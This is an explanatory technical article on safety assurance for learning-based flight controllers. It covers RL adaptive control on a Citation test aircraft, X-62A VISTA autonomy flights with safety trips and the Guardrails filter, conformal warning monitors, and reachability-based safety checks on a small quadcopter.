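The three roll failures had other causes. A Citation slowly drifts away from level flight if nobody corrects it, which limits how long the program can spend on preset movements. In one trial, the aircraft had left level flight by the end of the model-learning phase. The team switched to a more symmetrical signal and shortened the learning phases. In the next attempt at roll control, the aircraft stayed level during the first phase and the model predicted well, but training ended before the controller's parameters had settled, and the aircraft left level flight again.

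Continuous learning avoided these failures because the program could correct its estimates after taking control. To keep those estimates useful, it added a small, regular movement to every command. Without this movement, very different models would fit the data equally well in steady flight. The movement improves learning but makes control slightly less smooth.

### Did the controller adapt?

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, compare five roll trials flown in August at similar speeds and altitudes. Two used the normal setting, one had the landing gear down, one had the flaps at 15°, and one had them at 40°. The matrix version of P differed most between a normal trial and the trial with 40° flaps, which suggests that the controller had learned something about the change. Estimates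 of control effectiveness varied too much for a clear comparison. Each changed setting had only one trial, so it is hard to separate adaptation from chance.

The December trials were harder because the pilots changed the flap or landing gear setting while the controller was flying the aircraft. The controller handled all three trials that used only 15° of flap and the one that lowered the landing gear, but it failed in both trials that went on to 40°. It had managed 40° with slight oscillation when the pilots extended the flaps before engaging it, so it seems to have trouble adapting during the change. The verification paper gives no cause for these two failures and still marks adaptability to different settings as verified.

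These trials come closest to the project's purpose, since real damage also happens while the controller is flying. But flaps affect both wings in a planned way, and the team did not test an engine failure or a stuck control surface. An earlier version had handled a control-surface failure on a simulated F-16.

### The controller that lands is not the one that took off

Because the controller changes in response to gusts, sensor noise and the commands it receives, two flights that start identically can end with different controllers. Engineers therefore have to test the learning rule against the data sequences it might receive, as well as the states the aircraft might reach. Konatala and colleagues write in their verification paper that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace.

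They drew up 15 requirements and report checking 11. They did not verify response quality, fault tolerance, handling qualities for pilots, or resistance to wind and turbulence.

For the requirement on model uncertainty, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, to search for the aircraft with the largest tracking error that the controller might have to fly. A second program then adjusted Q to improve performance on that worst case. Engineers can repeat both steps until they find no more unacceptable cases.

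The search varied control effectiveness by up to 10%, inertia by 5% to 10%, and the position of the centre of gravity by 3 to 5 cm. These ranges are reasonable for an undamaged Citation, but an elevator that has lost half its effectiveness is far outside them. The search also placed no bounds on what the program could learn about the aircraft. In the pitch failures, the aircraft was an ordinary Citation, presumably within the tested range, but the learned model had the wrong sign.

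The watchdog might not catch such an error either. If pitch rate is changing by 5°/s every second, it changes by only 0.005°/s in a millisecond, so a model that predicts no change would look almost perfect one step ahead. Good predictions are also weak evidence that the later training phase will go well, as the roll failure after a good model fit showed. Konatala and colleagues propose monitoring P as well, and penalising estimates with the wrong sign, which would make such estimates less likely but not rule them out.

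### Putting bounds on what may be learned

In the elevator example, suppose the program may only use estimates of G between −1.2 and −0.3, and the true value lies in the same range. With γP fixed at 10, the gain stays between 0.78 and 1.58. Each step multiplies the error by 1 minus the product of the gain and the elevator's true strength. This factor lies between −0.90 and 0.77, so the error shrinks at every step for any estimate within the bounds.

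This proof also requires a bound on P. If P becomes negative, the denominator R + γPG² can approach zero, and the command can grow without limit. In the failed pitch trials, the matrix version of P lost the property that keeps the cost positive.

Bounds like these limit what the controller can adapt to, as well as the errors it can make. If incorrect maintenance reversed a control, the true G would be positive, and the bounds would keep the program from ever learning that value, so engineers have to decide in advance which failures the controller should handle.

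*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) includes such bounds in a control design for a drone. A conventional controller flies the aircraft, and an RL policy trained in simulation adjusts a correction during flight. A mathematical projection keeps the correction's parameters within a fixed set. A safety filter then limits bank and pitch to 30° and also limits the rotation rates. The filter uses control barrier functions, which are positive in safe states, and changes any command that would let one fall too quickly.

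When the filter changes a command, the aircraft departs from the reference motion that the learner uses as its target. The learner may then correct for the difference as if it were a fault in the aircraft, issuing stronger commands that work against the filter. Raguse and colleagues prevent this by including the filter's changes in the reference motion. When they left those changes out in a simulation, the learned parameters grew until they reached their bounds.

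The evidence comes from one simulated flight scenario. The filter also relies on known bounds on how large the unmodelled effects are and how quickly they change, which could be hard to justify for sudden damage. A related approach recalculates the safe region while a drone learns, so the limits can change with the data.

Other teams have continued this work on fixed-wing aircraft. Raguse and colleagues cite field experiments, published in 2023, on RL attitude control for fixed-wing drones. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), from TU Delft, applies a hybrid RL method to the Citation II's control system.

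### Warning a test pilot in time

Until engineers can bound the behaviour of a new controller or aircraft, a test crew has to know when to abandon a manoeuvre. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) propose a warning system with a chosen limit on how often it misses danger. They tested it in simulation on an aircraft with uncertain properties and a controller that does not learn.

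In their test, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alert should come at least 0.25 seconds earlier. The team simulated aircraft with randomly chosen properties until it had 50 unsafe flights. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It predicts the aircraft's motion 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three measurements.
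2. It compares the prediction with past simulated flights and calculates a score, which is low if the nearest match is an unsafe flight and high if it is a safe one.
3. It issues an alert if the score is at or below a threshold.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. If a new unsafe flight comes from the same distribution as the 50 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the monitor uses the 46th lowest score as its threshold. The new score then exceeds the threshold in only 5 of the 51 positions, or 9.8% of cases.

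This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the lowest useful limit depends on the number of unsafe flights. With 50 of them, it is about 2%. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 unsafe flights, which are easy to simulate but not feasible in real aircraft.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten datasets and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limits, and the monitor avoided most false alarms. One simpler method, which predicted the sideways acceleration directly and issued an alert when the prediction was too high, did better. The more general monitor may still be useful when danger depends on something harder to express, such as a detailed calculation of structural loads.

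A warning of 0.25 seconds leaves a pilot very little time. The punctual pilot in the ACAS X studies took five seconds to respond. A test pilot ready to abort would be faster, but some of the quarter-second would still pass before their hand began to move.

The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft resembles a random draw from the simulated ones. To monitor a controller like the one on PH-LAB, engineers would have to simulate its learning and the sensor errors that can distort it. The Citation team lacked accurate models of those sensors, so the simulations used to calibrate a monitor might not have included any elevator estimates with the wrong sign.

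## Learned agents and a safety filter on an F-16 test aircraft

The US Air Force has let learned controllers, or agents, fly a fighter jet in mock combat. Unlike the controller on the Citation, these agents changed only between flights, when engineers revised them.

The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16D that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, has used for more than two decades to test flight control systems. VISTA can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reports that recent upgrades added an interface for autonomous control. The interface sends an agent the aircraft's current state and translates the agent's commands into instructions for the flight controls.

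According to The Air Current, "safety trips" proven in the late 1990s protect the aircraft whatever the agent does. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the agent at any time.

This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and a trusted backup limit what an untrusted controller can do during operation. Nobody has to prove the agent is safe, as long as the monitor reacts early enough and the backup works from any state the agent leaves the aircraft in. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but that every test was low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

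### From the simulator to head-on passes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In August 2020, agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the competing agents, which switched between several learned policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight.

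Officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* said the ACE agents taught themselves to fight in "billions" of simulations and consistently beat human pilots there. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

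Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, tested its agents in three stages: detailed simulation, tests with the aircraft's hardware, and supervised flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives some of its criteria. An agent had to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Pilots would call off a fight below 10,000 ft or if the aircraft came within 1,000 ft of each other.

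In the first live flights, in December 2022, the agents flew against simulated opponents, so there was no opposing aircraft to collide with. DARPA, quoted by ADBR, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally head-on passes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the school's deputy commandant as saying the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 ft in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until then would have had almost no time to react, so the crew had to rely on separation limits that took effect earlier and on an agent that had learned to keep its distance.

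Pilots on early flights found Shield AI's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and recommended tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this rule into the agent's training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

### Twenty-one flights without a takeover

Officials said the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots had not needed to take control in the flights leading up to the dogfights either. The Test Pilot School's commandant,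 quoted by The Debrief, said the agents broke none of the training rules.

These are statements by officials, not published measurements. Even if they are accurate, 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only if the same system flew every time, but the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

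The claim also covers only takeovers that a pilot initiated. A safety trip disengages the agent without the pilot touching the switch, and the officials do not say how many trips or dogfights there were. The dogfight results are classified. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, while the Department of Defense describes 21 flights in total, so it is unclear how many flights involved a human opponent.

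The Department of Defense acknowledged that the team was working "in advance of formal verification methods" for such agents. The team therefore relied on training and testing for evidence of the agents' behaviour, and on the aircraft to protect the crew.

### Missile evasion and live intercepts

Lockheed Martin's agents first controlled the X-62A in a project called Have Remy, which the company announced in February 2026. Participants told Aerospace America that the flights took place the previous autumn. The agents had to dodge simulated missiles. Engineers trained dozens of them in simple simulators with randomly varied settings, hoping the real aircraft would fall within the range. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators. At least five reached the aircraft, after test pilot students had watched them perform the manoeuvres in a ground simulator.

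The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots. In one unexpected manoeuvre, the agent needed to turn left but banked right and pitched the nose towards the aircraft's belly, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

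Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (individual planned trials within a flight) and describes the transfer from simulation as robust. The company does not give the difference between the simulated and flown trajectories, which would be a useful measurement. It may have such data, since it mentions algorithms that monitored how closely the agents reproduced their simulated behaviour.

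In April 2026, a project called Have Heat replaced the simulated target with a real one. An agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A safety pilot was aboard for every flight, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

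| Campaign | Reported figures | Figures missing from the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2022–2023 | 21 flights, no pilot takeovers | Number of dogfights, their results, safety trips |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Over 100 test points in about six flights | Missiles evaded, runs that ended at a safety limit |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Attempts, closest distances, takeovers |

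The agent's success rate can't be calculated from its 27 intercepts without the number of attempts. The rate would be 100% for 27 attempts but about two thirds for 40.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things VISTA flights had not covered. Have Heat added real sensors, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the T-38 tried to escape. DARPA and the Air Force have since begun similar flights on ordinary F-16s. According to DARPA (2026), a pilot stays aboard and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

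### A limit that tightens near the boundary

A safety trip protects the aircraft by ending the test. That is too drastic for an agent that has to keep flying close to a limit, such as the edge of its permitted airspace. A safety filter can instead correct individual commands and leave the agent in control. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For an altitude floor, h can be the height above the floor.

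Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that keeps h from becoming negative. In its simplest form, it is

dh/dt ≥ −a × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With a = 0.1 per second, the limits on descent are:

| Height above the floor | Fastest permitted descent |
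|---|---|
| 300 m | 30 m/s |
| 50 m | 5 m/s |
| 10 m | 1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

An aircraft that always descends at the limit takes about 18 seconds to go from 300 m to 50 m. It never goes through the floor, because the permitted descent rate shrinks with the remaining height. The pilots applied the same idea when they advised Shield AI to tie closing speed to distance.

If a pilot 50 m above the floor commands a descent of 20 m/s, the usual filter substitutes the closest permitted command, a descent of 5 m/s. It leaves a command to climb unchanged.

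Increasing a lets the pilot descend faster before the filter intervenes, but the aircraft must then level off more sharply. Following the limit exactly requires an upward acceleration of a² × h. At h = 300 m, this is a gentle 3 m/s² for a = 0.1. For a = 0.5 it is 75 m/s², more than seven times the acceleration of gravity, so the rule would allow a dive that the aircraft might be unable to pull out of.

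The filter checks one inequality at the current state, so it needs no table. Unlike the reach-avoid recursion, this condition involves no probabilities and no search for the best policy. But the guarantee depends on finding an h for which a suitable command always exists.

### When the descent rate lags behind the command

Height above the floor is not such a function for a real aircraft, because the pilot cannot set the descent rate directly. Pulling the stick increases the load factor (lift divided by weight, expressed in g), and the extra lift gradually bends the flight path upwards.

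Suppose an aircraft 50 m above the floor is descending at 30 m/s. It takes one second to respond to a command and can then accelerate upwards at 5 m/s². It loses 30 m before it responds and another 90 m while it levels off, so it needs 120 m and goes through the floor. The simple rule would limit the descent to 5 m/s at this point, but no command could slow the aircraft to that speed in time.

Molnar and colleagues describe a high-order barrier function, which takes the descent rate into account:

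h_e = dh/dt + a × h.

The filter now applies the same kind of condition to h_e as it did to h. The rate of change of h_e includes the vertical acceleration, which responds to the stick much sooner than the descent rate does. If the aircraft descends steadily at 20 m/s and a = 0.1 in both conditions, the simple rule first intervenes at a height of 200 m, while the high-order version requires the aircraft to start levelling off at 400 m.

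Even this is too simple for an F-16, because the load factor also takes time to change. The aircraft also has to roll before it can turn away from a boundary, which adds a further delay. Molnar and colleagues compared the high-order method with backstepping, which builds the barrier function through these layers of dynamics one at a time. They found that the function must be constructed carefully for the filter to use rolling, as well as pitching and acceleration, to avoid danger.

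Their guarantee also assumes that commands can be as large as necessary. The formal guarantee is lost if the controller limits a command to what the aircraft can do, or relaxes the safety condition when no permitted command satisfies it. In their simulations, the team tuned the controllers so that commands stayed within reasonable bounds.

### Blending the pilot's command with a backup turn

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with the limits on commands by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft is able to fly. Their filter, Guardrails, uses a level 180-degree turn as its backup. This takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without bringing it closer to the floor or the ceiling. The filter repeats three steps throughout the flight:

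1. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state.
2. It finds the smallest value of h along the simulated path and checks that the turn ends in a safe condition. The lower of these two safety values is the margin, h_I.
3. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The smaller the margin, the more weight the backup gets.

If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can recover without breaking any of the limits. In the example of a 30 m/s descent, the aircraft is 50 m above the floor but needs 120 m to level off, so the margin is −70 m. Guardrails has to intervene before the margin falls below zero.

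Singletary and colleagues call the set of states with a margin of at least zero the implicit safe set, because the program only tests whether the current state belongs to the set and never calculates the whole set. Their aircraft model has eight state variables, too many for a grid, but Guardrails only has to simulate one turn at a time.

The blended command is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

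where λ = e^(−β × h_I), and λ = 1 if the margin is negative. The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup takes over. Suppose β is 0.02 per metre, the pilot pushes the nose down by commanding 0.5 g, and the backup commands 1.5 g to pull out of the dive.

| Margin | λ | Blended load factor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.02 | 0.52 g |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.64 g |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 1.32 g |
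| 0 m | 1.00 | 1.50 g |

Level flight requires 1 g, which the blend reaches at a margin of about 35 m, so a pilot who kept pushing could not hold the aircraft in a dive below roughly that height. With β = 0.01, the blend would reach 1 g at about 69 m.

The blend takes little computation. A conventional filter of this kind would have to compute how the margin changes with each state variable to find the closest safe command, which is slow for an aircraft model. However, a blend may change a command more than necessary. At a margin of 10 m, a pilot who pulled up at 3 g would get only about 1.8 g, although the stronger pull would be safer. The pilot regains authority as the aircraft levels off and the margin grows.

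### Fourteen test points over Edwards

An earlier version of Guardrails had stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall. Singletary and colleagues then tested the filter on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load went over the limit by a fraction of a g |
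| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Stayed within both limits, with mild oscillation |
| Geofence (a virtual wall) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the wall and stayed inside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both together, about 5 degrees nose down | Banked to about 60 degrees and pulled 1 to 3 g |
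| Geofence, floor and load factor | Flew at the wall twice, and in another test repeatedly for ten minutes | Stayed inside the wall and above the floor, with slight load overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate over 14 test points, so their definition of success allows for the overshoots. If the points were independent trials of equal difficulty, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. This estimate is rough, because the points tested different limits and some included several attempts to break them. The article also plots the pilot's command, the filter's command and the aircraft's response over time, which is much more informative than the count of successes.

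In the load-factor test, Guardrails capped the command at 4 g instead of using the blend. This assumed that the load factor approaches its commanded value smoothly and never exceeds it. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, which caused the overshoots. The team suggests capping the command slightly below the true limit or modelling the response in more detail.

In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. λ fell quickly when the pilot turned back from a limit. The oscillation appeared when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, because the filter's share of control rose and fell as the aircraft moved up and down. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but the team preferred to leave the pilot with more control. The filter also began to intervene quite far from the floor, which reduces the airspace the pilot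 can use.

The combined test of the geofence and the floor ended when the pilot took over from Guardrails, about 40 seconds after the filter began to intervene. The article does not explain why. A takeover that ends a test early leaves less evidence about whether the filter could have kept the aircraft safe.

All the altitude limits were thousands of feet above the ground, so the pilot could test them aggressively without much risk. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) recommends similar precautions for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft back into formation while constrained by a geofence and a collision-avoidance filter. The limits would leave a safety pilot enough space to recover if the filter failed, and the team would try every scenario in simulation first.

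### What the guarantee assumes

Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the implicit safe set stays there, but only for their model of the aircraft. In the model, the aircraft is a point that always flies exactly where its nose is pointing, at constant airspeed and with no wind.

Wind could matter most for the geofence. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, an aircraft flying straight at the wall needs about 2.4 km to turn parallel to it, and the turn takes about 18 seconds. A 20 m/s wind blowing towards the wall would carry the aircraft about 370 m further in that time. The filter would respond to the drift by giving the backup more control, but once the backup had full control, the filter could do no more, and the aircraft could cross the boundary. Engineers can allow for this by moving the virtual wall inwards, but they have to decide how strong a wind to plan for.

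The filter also needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's state. If the altimeter reads 30 m too high, Guardrails enforces a floor that is 30 m too low. An error in the roll angle or speed is harder to allow for, because it changes the whole simulated turn.

The aircraft must also be able to fly the backup manoeuvre, which damage or a loss of speed could prevent. If a control surface lost half its effect, as in the Citation example, the simulation would overestimate how well the aircraft could turn. A slower aircraft generates less lift, so it may be unable to reach the load factor that the backup needs. The team reports rapid losses of speed during some tests and suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

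Finally, the limits must be compatible with each other. A limit of 4 g allows a level turn at a bank angle of up to about 75 degrees, which the aircraft reached in one of the combined tests. At 200 m/s, that gives a turning radius of about 1.1 km. A limit of 2 g would allow only 60 degrees and more than double the radius, so the filter would have to start the turn much earlier. If two virtual walls met at a sharp corner, there might be no room to turn. The proof does not cover an aircraft already in such a position, because its margin is negative and the backup turn would break a limit.

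### With a learned agent in the pilot's place

A human pilot gave all the commands in the flight tests, so the tests do not show how Guardrails works with a learned agent. Singletary and colleagues present the filter as suitable for both human pilots and learned agents, and the mathematics largely supports them. The proof holds regardless of who is flying or how good the commands are, provided the commands change continuously with the aircraft's state. A neural network that outputs a load factor would normally meet this condition, but an agent that picks one of several fixed manoeuvres might not, because its choice can jump from one to another, as the advisories of the ACAS Xu networks do.

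The backup turn is a bigger obstacle because it assumes that the aircraft is upright, banked less than 90 degrees. The Have Remy agents often rolled the aircraft upside down and pulled to avoid a missile. One also flew at negative g, well outside the 0.2 to 4 g range of the Guardrails tests. A filter for such agents would need a backup that can recover from inverted flight, and the filter's limits would rule out some of the manoeuvres the agents learned.

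A filter can also make an agent less effective without making the aircraft less safe. Near a limit, the aircraft no longer responds to commands as it did in training, so the agent may reach unfamiliar states and make poor choices. Including the filter in the training simulator would let the agent learn how the filter behaves.

The closest reported flight test took place in April 2026, alongside Have Heat. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler does not say whether these rules used Guardrails, how often they overrode the agent, or whether the aircraft stayed within its limits.

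## A drone that learns unknown disturbances in flight

The filter flown on the X-62A simulates a recovery turn in still air, so it does not allow for wind pushing the aircraft towards the boundary. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) tested a safety check that allows for unknown pushes and learns their strength during the flight. They flew a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter, through a model canyon in their laboratory. The canyon narrowed along the route, and its walls reflected more and more of the drone's own airflow back at it. A neural network steered the drone while still learning to fly it.

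### Where the drone could be one second from now

The safety check uses reachability analysis to calculate the forward reachable set, which contains every state a vehicle could reach within a given time if the disturbances stay within stated bounds. If this set touches no obstacle, no disturbance within the bounds can cause a collision in that time. Hentzen and colleagues rejected this worst-case approach for thunderstorms, and here too a very cautious bound can rule out every route.

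Suppose air currents can accelerate a hovering drone sideways by up to 1 m/s². A constant acceleration a moves it ½ × a × t² in t seconds, so after one second its position is uncertain by 0.5 m either way. If the drone learns that the currents never exceed 0.4 m/s², the uncertainty falls to 0.2 m. A drone 0.1 m wide then needs a passage only 0.5 m wide instead of 1.1 m, so the check now allows a 0.7 m passage that it used to rule out.

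The result also depends on how far ahead the check predicts. With the bound of 1 m/s², the position uncertainty is 0.125 m after half a second and 2 m after two seconds. A short look-ahead permits more actions, but may reveal a wall too late to avoid it.

### Zonotopes

The canyon drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, which is too many for a grid recalculated in flight. Hadjiloizou and colleagues instead describe the reachable set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides. It is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can get by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1.

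The program moves a zonotope forward in time with two operations. It multiplies the centre and every generator by the same matrix to account for the vehicle's motion, and it accounts for a new disturbance by adding that disturbance's generators to the list, an operation known as a Minkowski sum.

The one-second example takes two steps of half a second, with position and speed as the variables:

1. In the first step, a push of up to 1 m/s² adds the generator (0.125 m, 0.5 m/s).
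2. In the second step, a speed of 0.5 m/s carries the drone another 0.25 m, so this generator becomes (0.375 m, 0.5 m/s). The new push adds a second generator, (0.125 m, 0.5 m/s).

The position parts add up to 0.5 m, as before. The program can check the distance to a flat wall with the same kind of sum.

With disturbances on all six variables, each step adds six generators, so 50 steps produce 300 generators, or 1,800 numbers. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) keeps such lists short by replacing a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The larger shape contains the original, so the check may reject a safe command but will not accept an unsafe one. Bjørn and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as inconclusive.

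These operations require a linear model, and a quadcopter is approximately linear only at small tilt angles. At a tilt of 30 degrees, the vertical part of its thrust falls by 13%, a loss the linear model does not include. Hadjiloizou and colleagues propose adjusting the limits on commands and states to allow for such errors, but do not say how large the adjustments were.

The backward reachable set is harder to calculate. It contains the states from which the vehicle can reach a target under every possible disturbance. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) describes this as a game in which the controller chooses a command and the environment then chooses a disturbance. If the target extends 0.5 m on either side of a point and the wind can shift the vehicle by 0.2 m, the controller has to aim within 0.3 m of that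 point.

Shrinking a set in this way is called taking a Minkowski difference. The difference of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope, so Yang and Ozay use a linear program to find a zonotope that fits inside the true set. On two aircraft models with six variables each, the exact calculation stalled at the third step, while theirs continued past the 39th. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) presents a later method whose computation grows as the number of variables raised to a power between 3 and 4.5. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the computation by about 8 to 23, far less than on a grid.

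### From a proposed command to a new disturbance model

The canyon drone's program repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The neural network compares the drone's state with its goal and proposes a thrust, a roll angle and a pitch angle.
2. A regression model uses recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps. The program sets the bounds at three standard deviations either side of the mean.
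3. The program calculates the forward reachable set for the proposed command under these bounds.
4. It accepts the command if this set touches no obstacle and lies inside the backward reachable set of the drone's current state, which means that the drone could return to where it is now.
5. Otherwise, a conventional controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) supplies the command, and the network skips its training step.
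6. Motion-capture cameras measure the next state. The difference between this state and the one that the model predicts for still air is the disturbance. The program stores it and uses the stored data to update the regression model.

This is a form of runtime assurance, like the safety trips on the X-62A, but its limits change with the data. On the Citation, the controller itself learned, and no filter corrected its commands.

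The return test in step 4 is meant to keep the drone out of dead ends by checking that it can always return to an earlier safe state. However, no controller can guarantee a return to one exact point if an unknown push can move the drone at every step. Under the standard definition of the Minkowski difference, which Yang and Ozay use, no earlier state would qualify and the test would reject every command.

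The formula that Hadjiloizou and colleagues print avoids this by requiring only that the drone can return under at least one disturbance within the bounds, rather than under every one. That requirement contradicts their definition of the backward reachable set. If their program follows the formula, a command passes the test even if the drone would need a helpful gust to get back.

The backup controller also has no proof of safety. Hadjiloizou and colleagues designed it for a drone without disturbances, and they say that backup commands in general can be either provably safe or only well behaved in practice.

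### Ten flights through the canyon

The drone flew towards a series of goals spaced 10 cm apart, then 5 cm apart once it entered the canyon. It received a new goal every 10 seconds if it had kept its position and speed close enough to the previous goal for half a second. The calculations ran on an ordinary laptop processor.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared the learned bounds with fixed bounds that covered the worst disturbance they expected. They kept the rest of the system the same.

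| | Fixed bounds | Learned bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 5 | 5 |
| Commands accepted in the canyon | 24.99% | 63.1% |
| Replaced commands in the flight shown in detail | Long unbroken runs | Scattered |

To calculate these percentages, the team divided the floor plan into 2 cm squares, found the share of commands accepted in each square, and averaged these shares over the squares the drone visited. Each visited square therefore counts equally, regardless of how long the drone spent there.

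The increase from 25% to 63% shows that the learned bounds made the check less restrictive, but it does not show that the additional commands were safe. Narrower bounds always shrink the forward reachable set, so more commands pass the obstacle test, and bounds of zero would probably have raised the percentage further. The article does not report how often the real disturbance went outside the learned bounds, which a reader would need to know to judge safety. It says that the bounds captured the disturbance sufficiently and plots one flight.

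The article also does not report the number of collisions, and its conclusion claims only "the potential to not compromise the safety of the system". Even if none of the five flights with learned bounds hit a wall, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate would be 45%.

The size of the improvement depends on how cautious the fixed bounds were. Fixed bounds based on the largest disturbance measured in earlier flights might have provided much of the same gain. A third group of flights with those bounds would have shown how much learning during the flight added.

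### Did the network learn more?

The network trained only when the check accepted its command, so Hadjiloizou and colleagues use the share of accepted commands as a proxy for how much the network could learn. They do not report whether the network flew better after the flights with learned bounds.

The network could also have trained on the commands that the check rejected. Its training error is the distance between its command and the one that the LQR would give in the same state, which the program can calculate whether or not the check accepts the network's command. This error trains the network to copy the LQR, so at best the network can match it.

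Less restrictive bounds could matter more for a network that learns from the results of its own commands, because when the backup takes over, the drone's movement no longer shows what the network's command would have done. Interventions slowed learning in an earlier quadcopter experiment, described below.

### Calm data and the next gust

A bound learned in calm air can be too low when a gust arrives. In the 0.7 m passage, the drone has 0.3 m of free space on each side. With a learned bound of 0.4 m/s², the check lets the drone enter. If a gust then accelerates it toward a wall at 1 m/s², it reaches the wall in 0.77 seconds unless the controller responds.

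The controller issues about 50 commands a second, so it will normally respond well before then. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to start pushing back. If it can accelerate the drone at 2 m/s² against the gust, the drone stops after drifting 0.09 m. At only 1.1 m/s², the drone needs 0.5 m to stop and hits the wall. So if the bound is wrong, whether the drone avoids a crash depends on the backup controller, which the check does not test.

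Hadjiloizou and colleagues assume that the disturbances roughly follow a normal distribution and are "well-behaved". They consider wind gusts well behaved, but say that the system does not handle abrupt pushes, such as a person shoving the drone. They suggest that the regression could predict more features of the distribution if a normal one fits badly.

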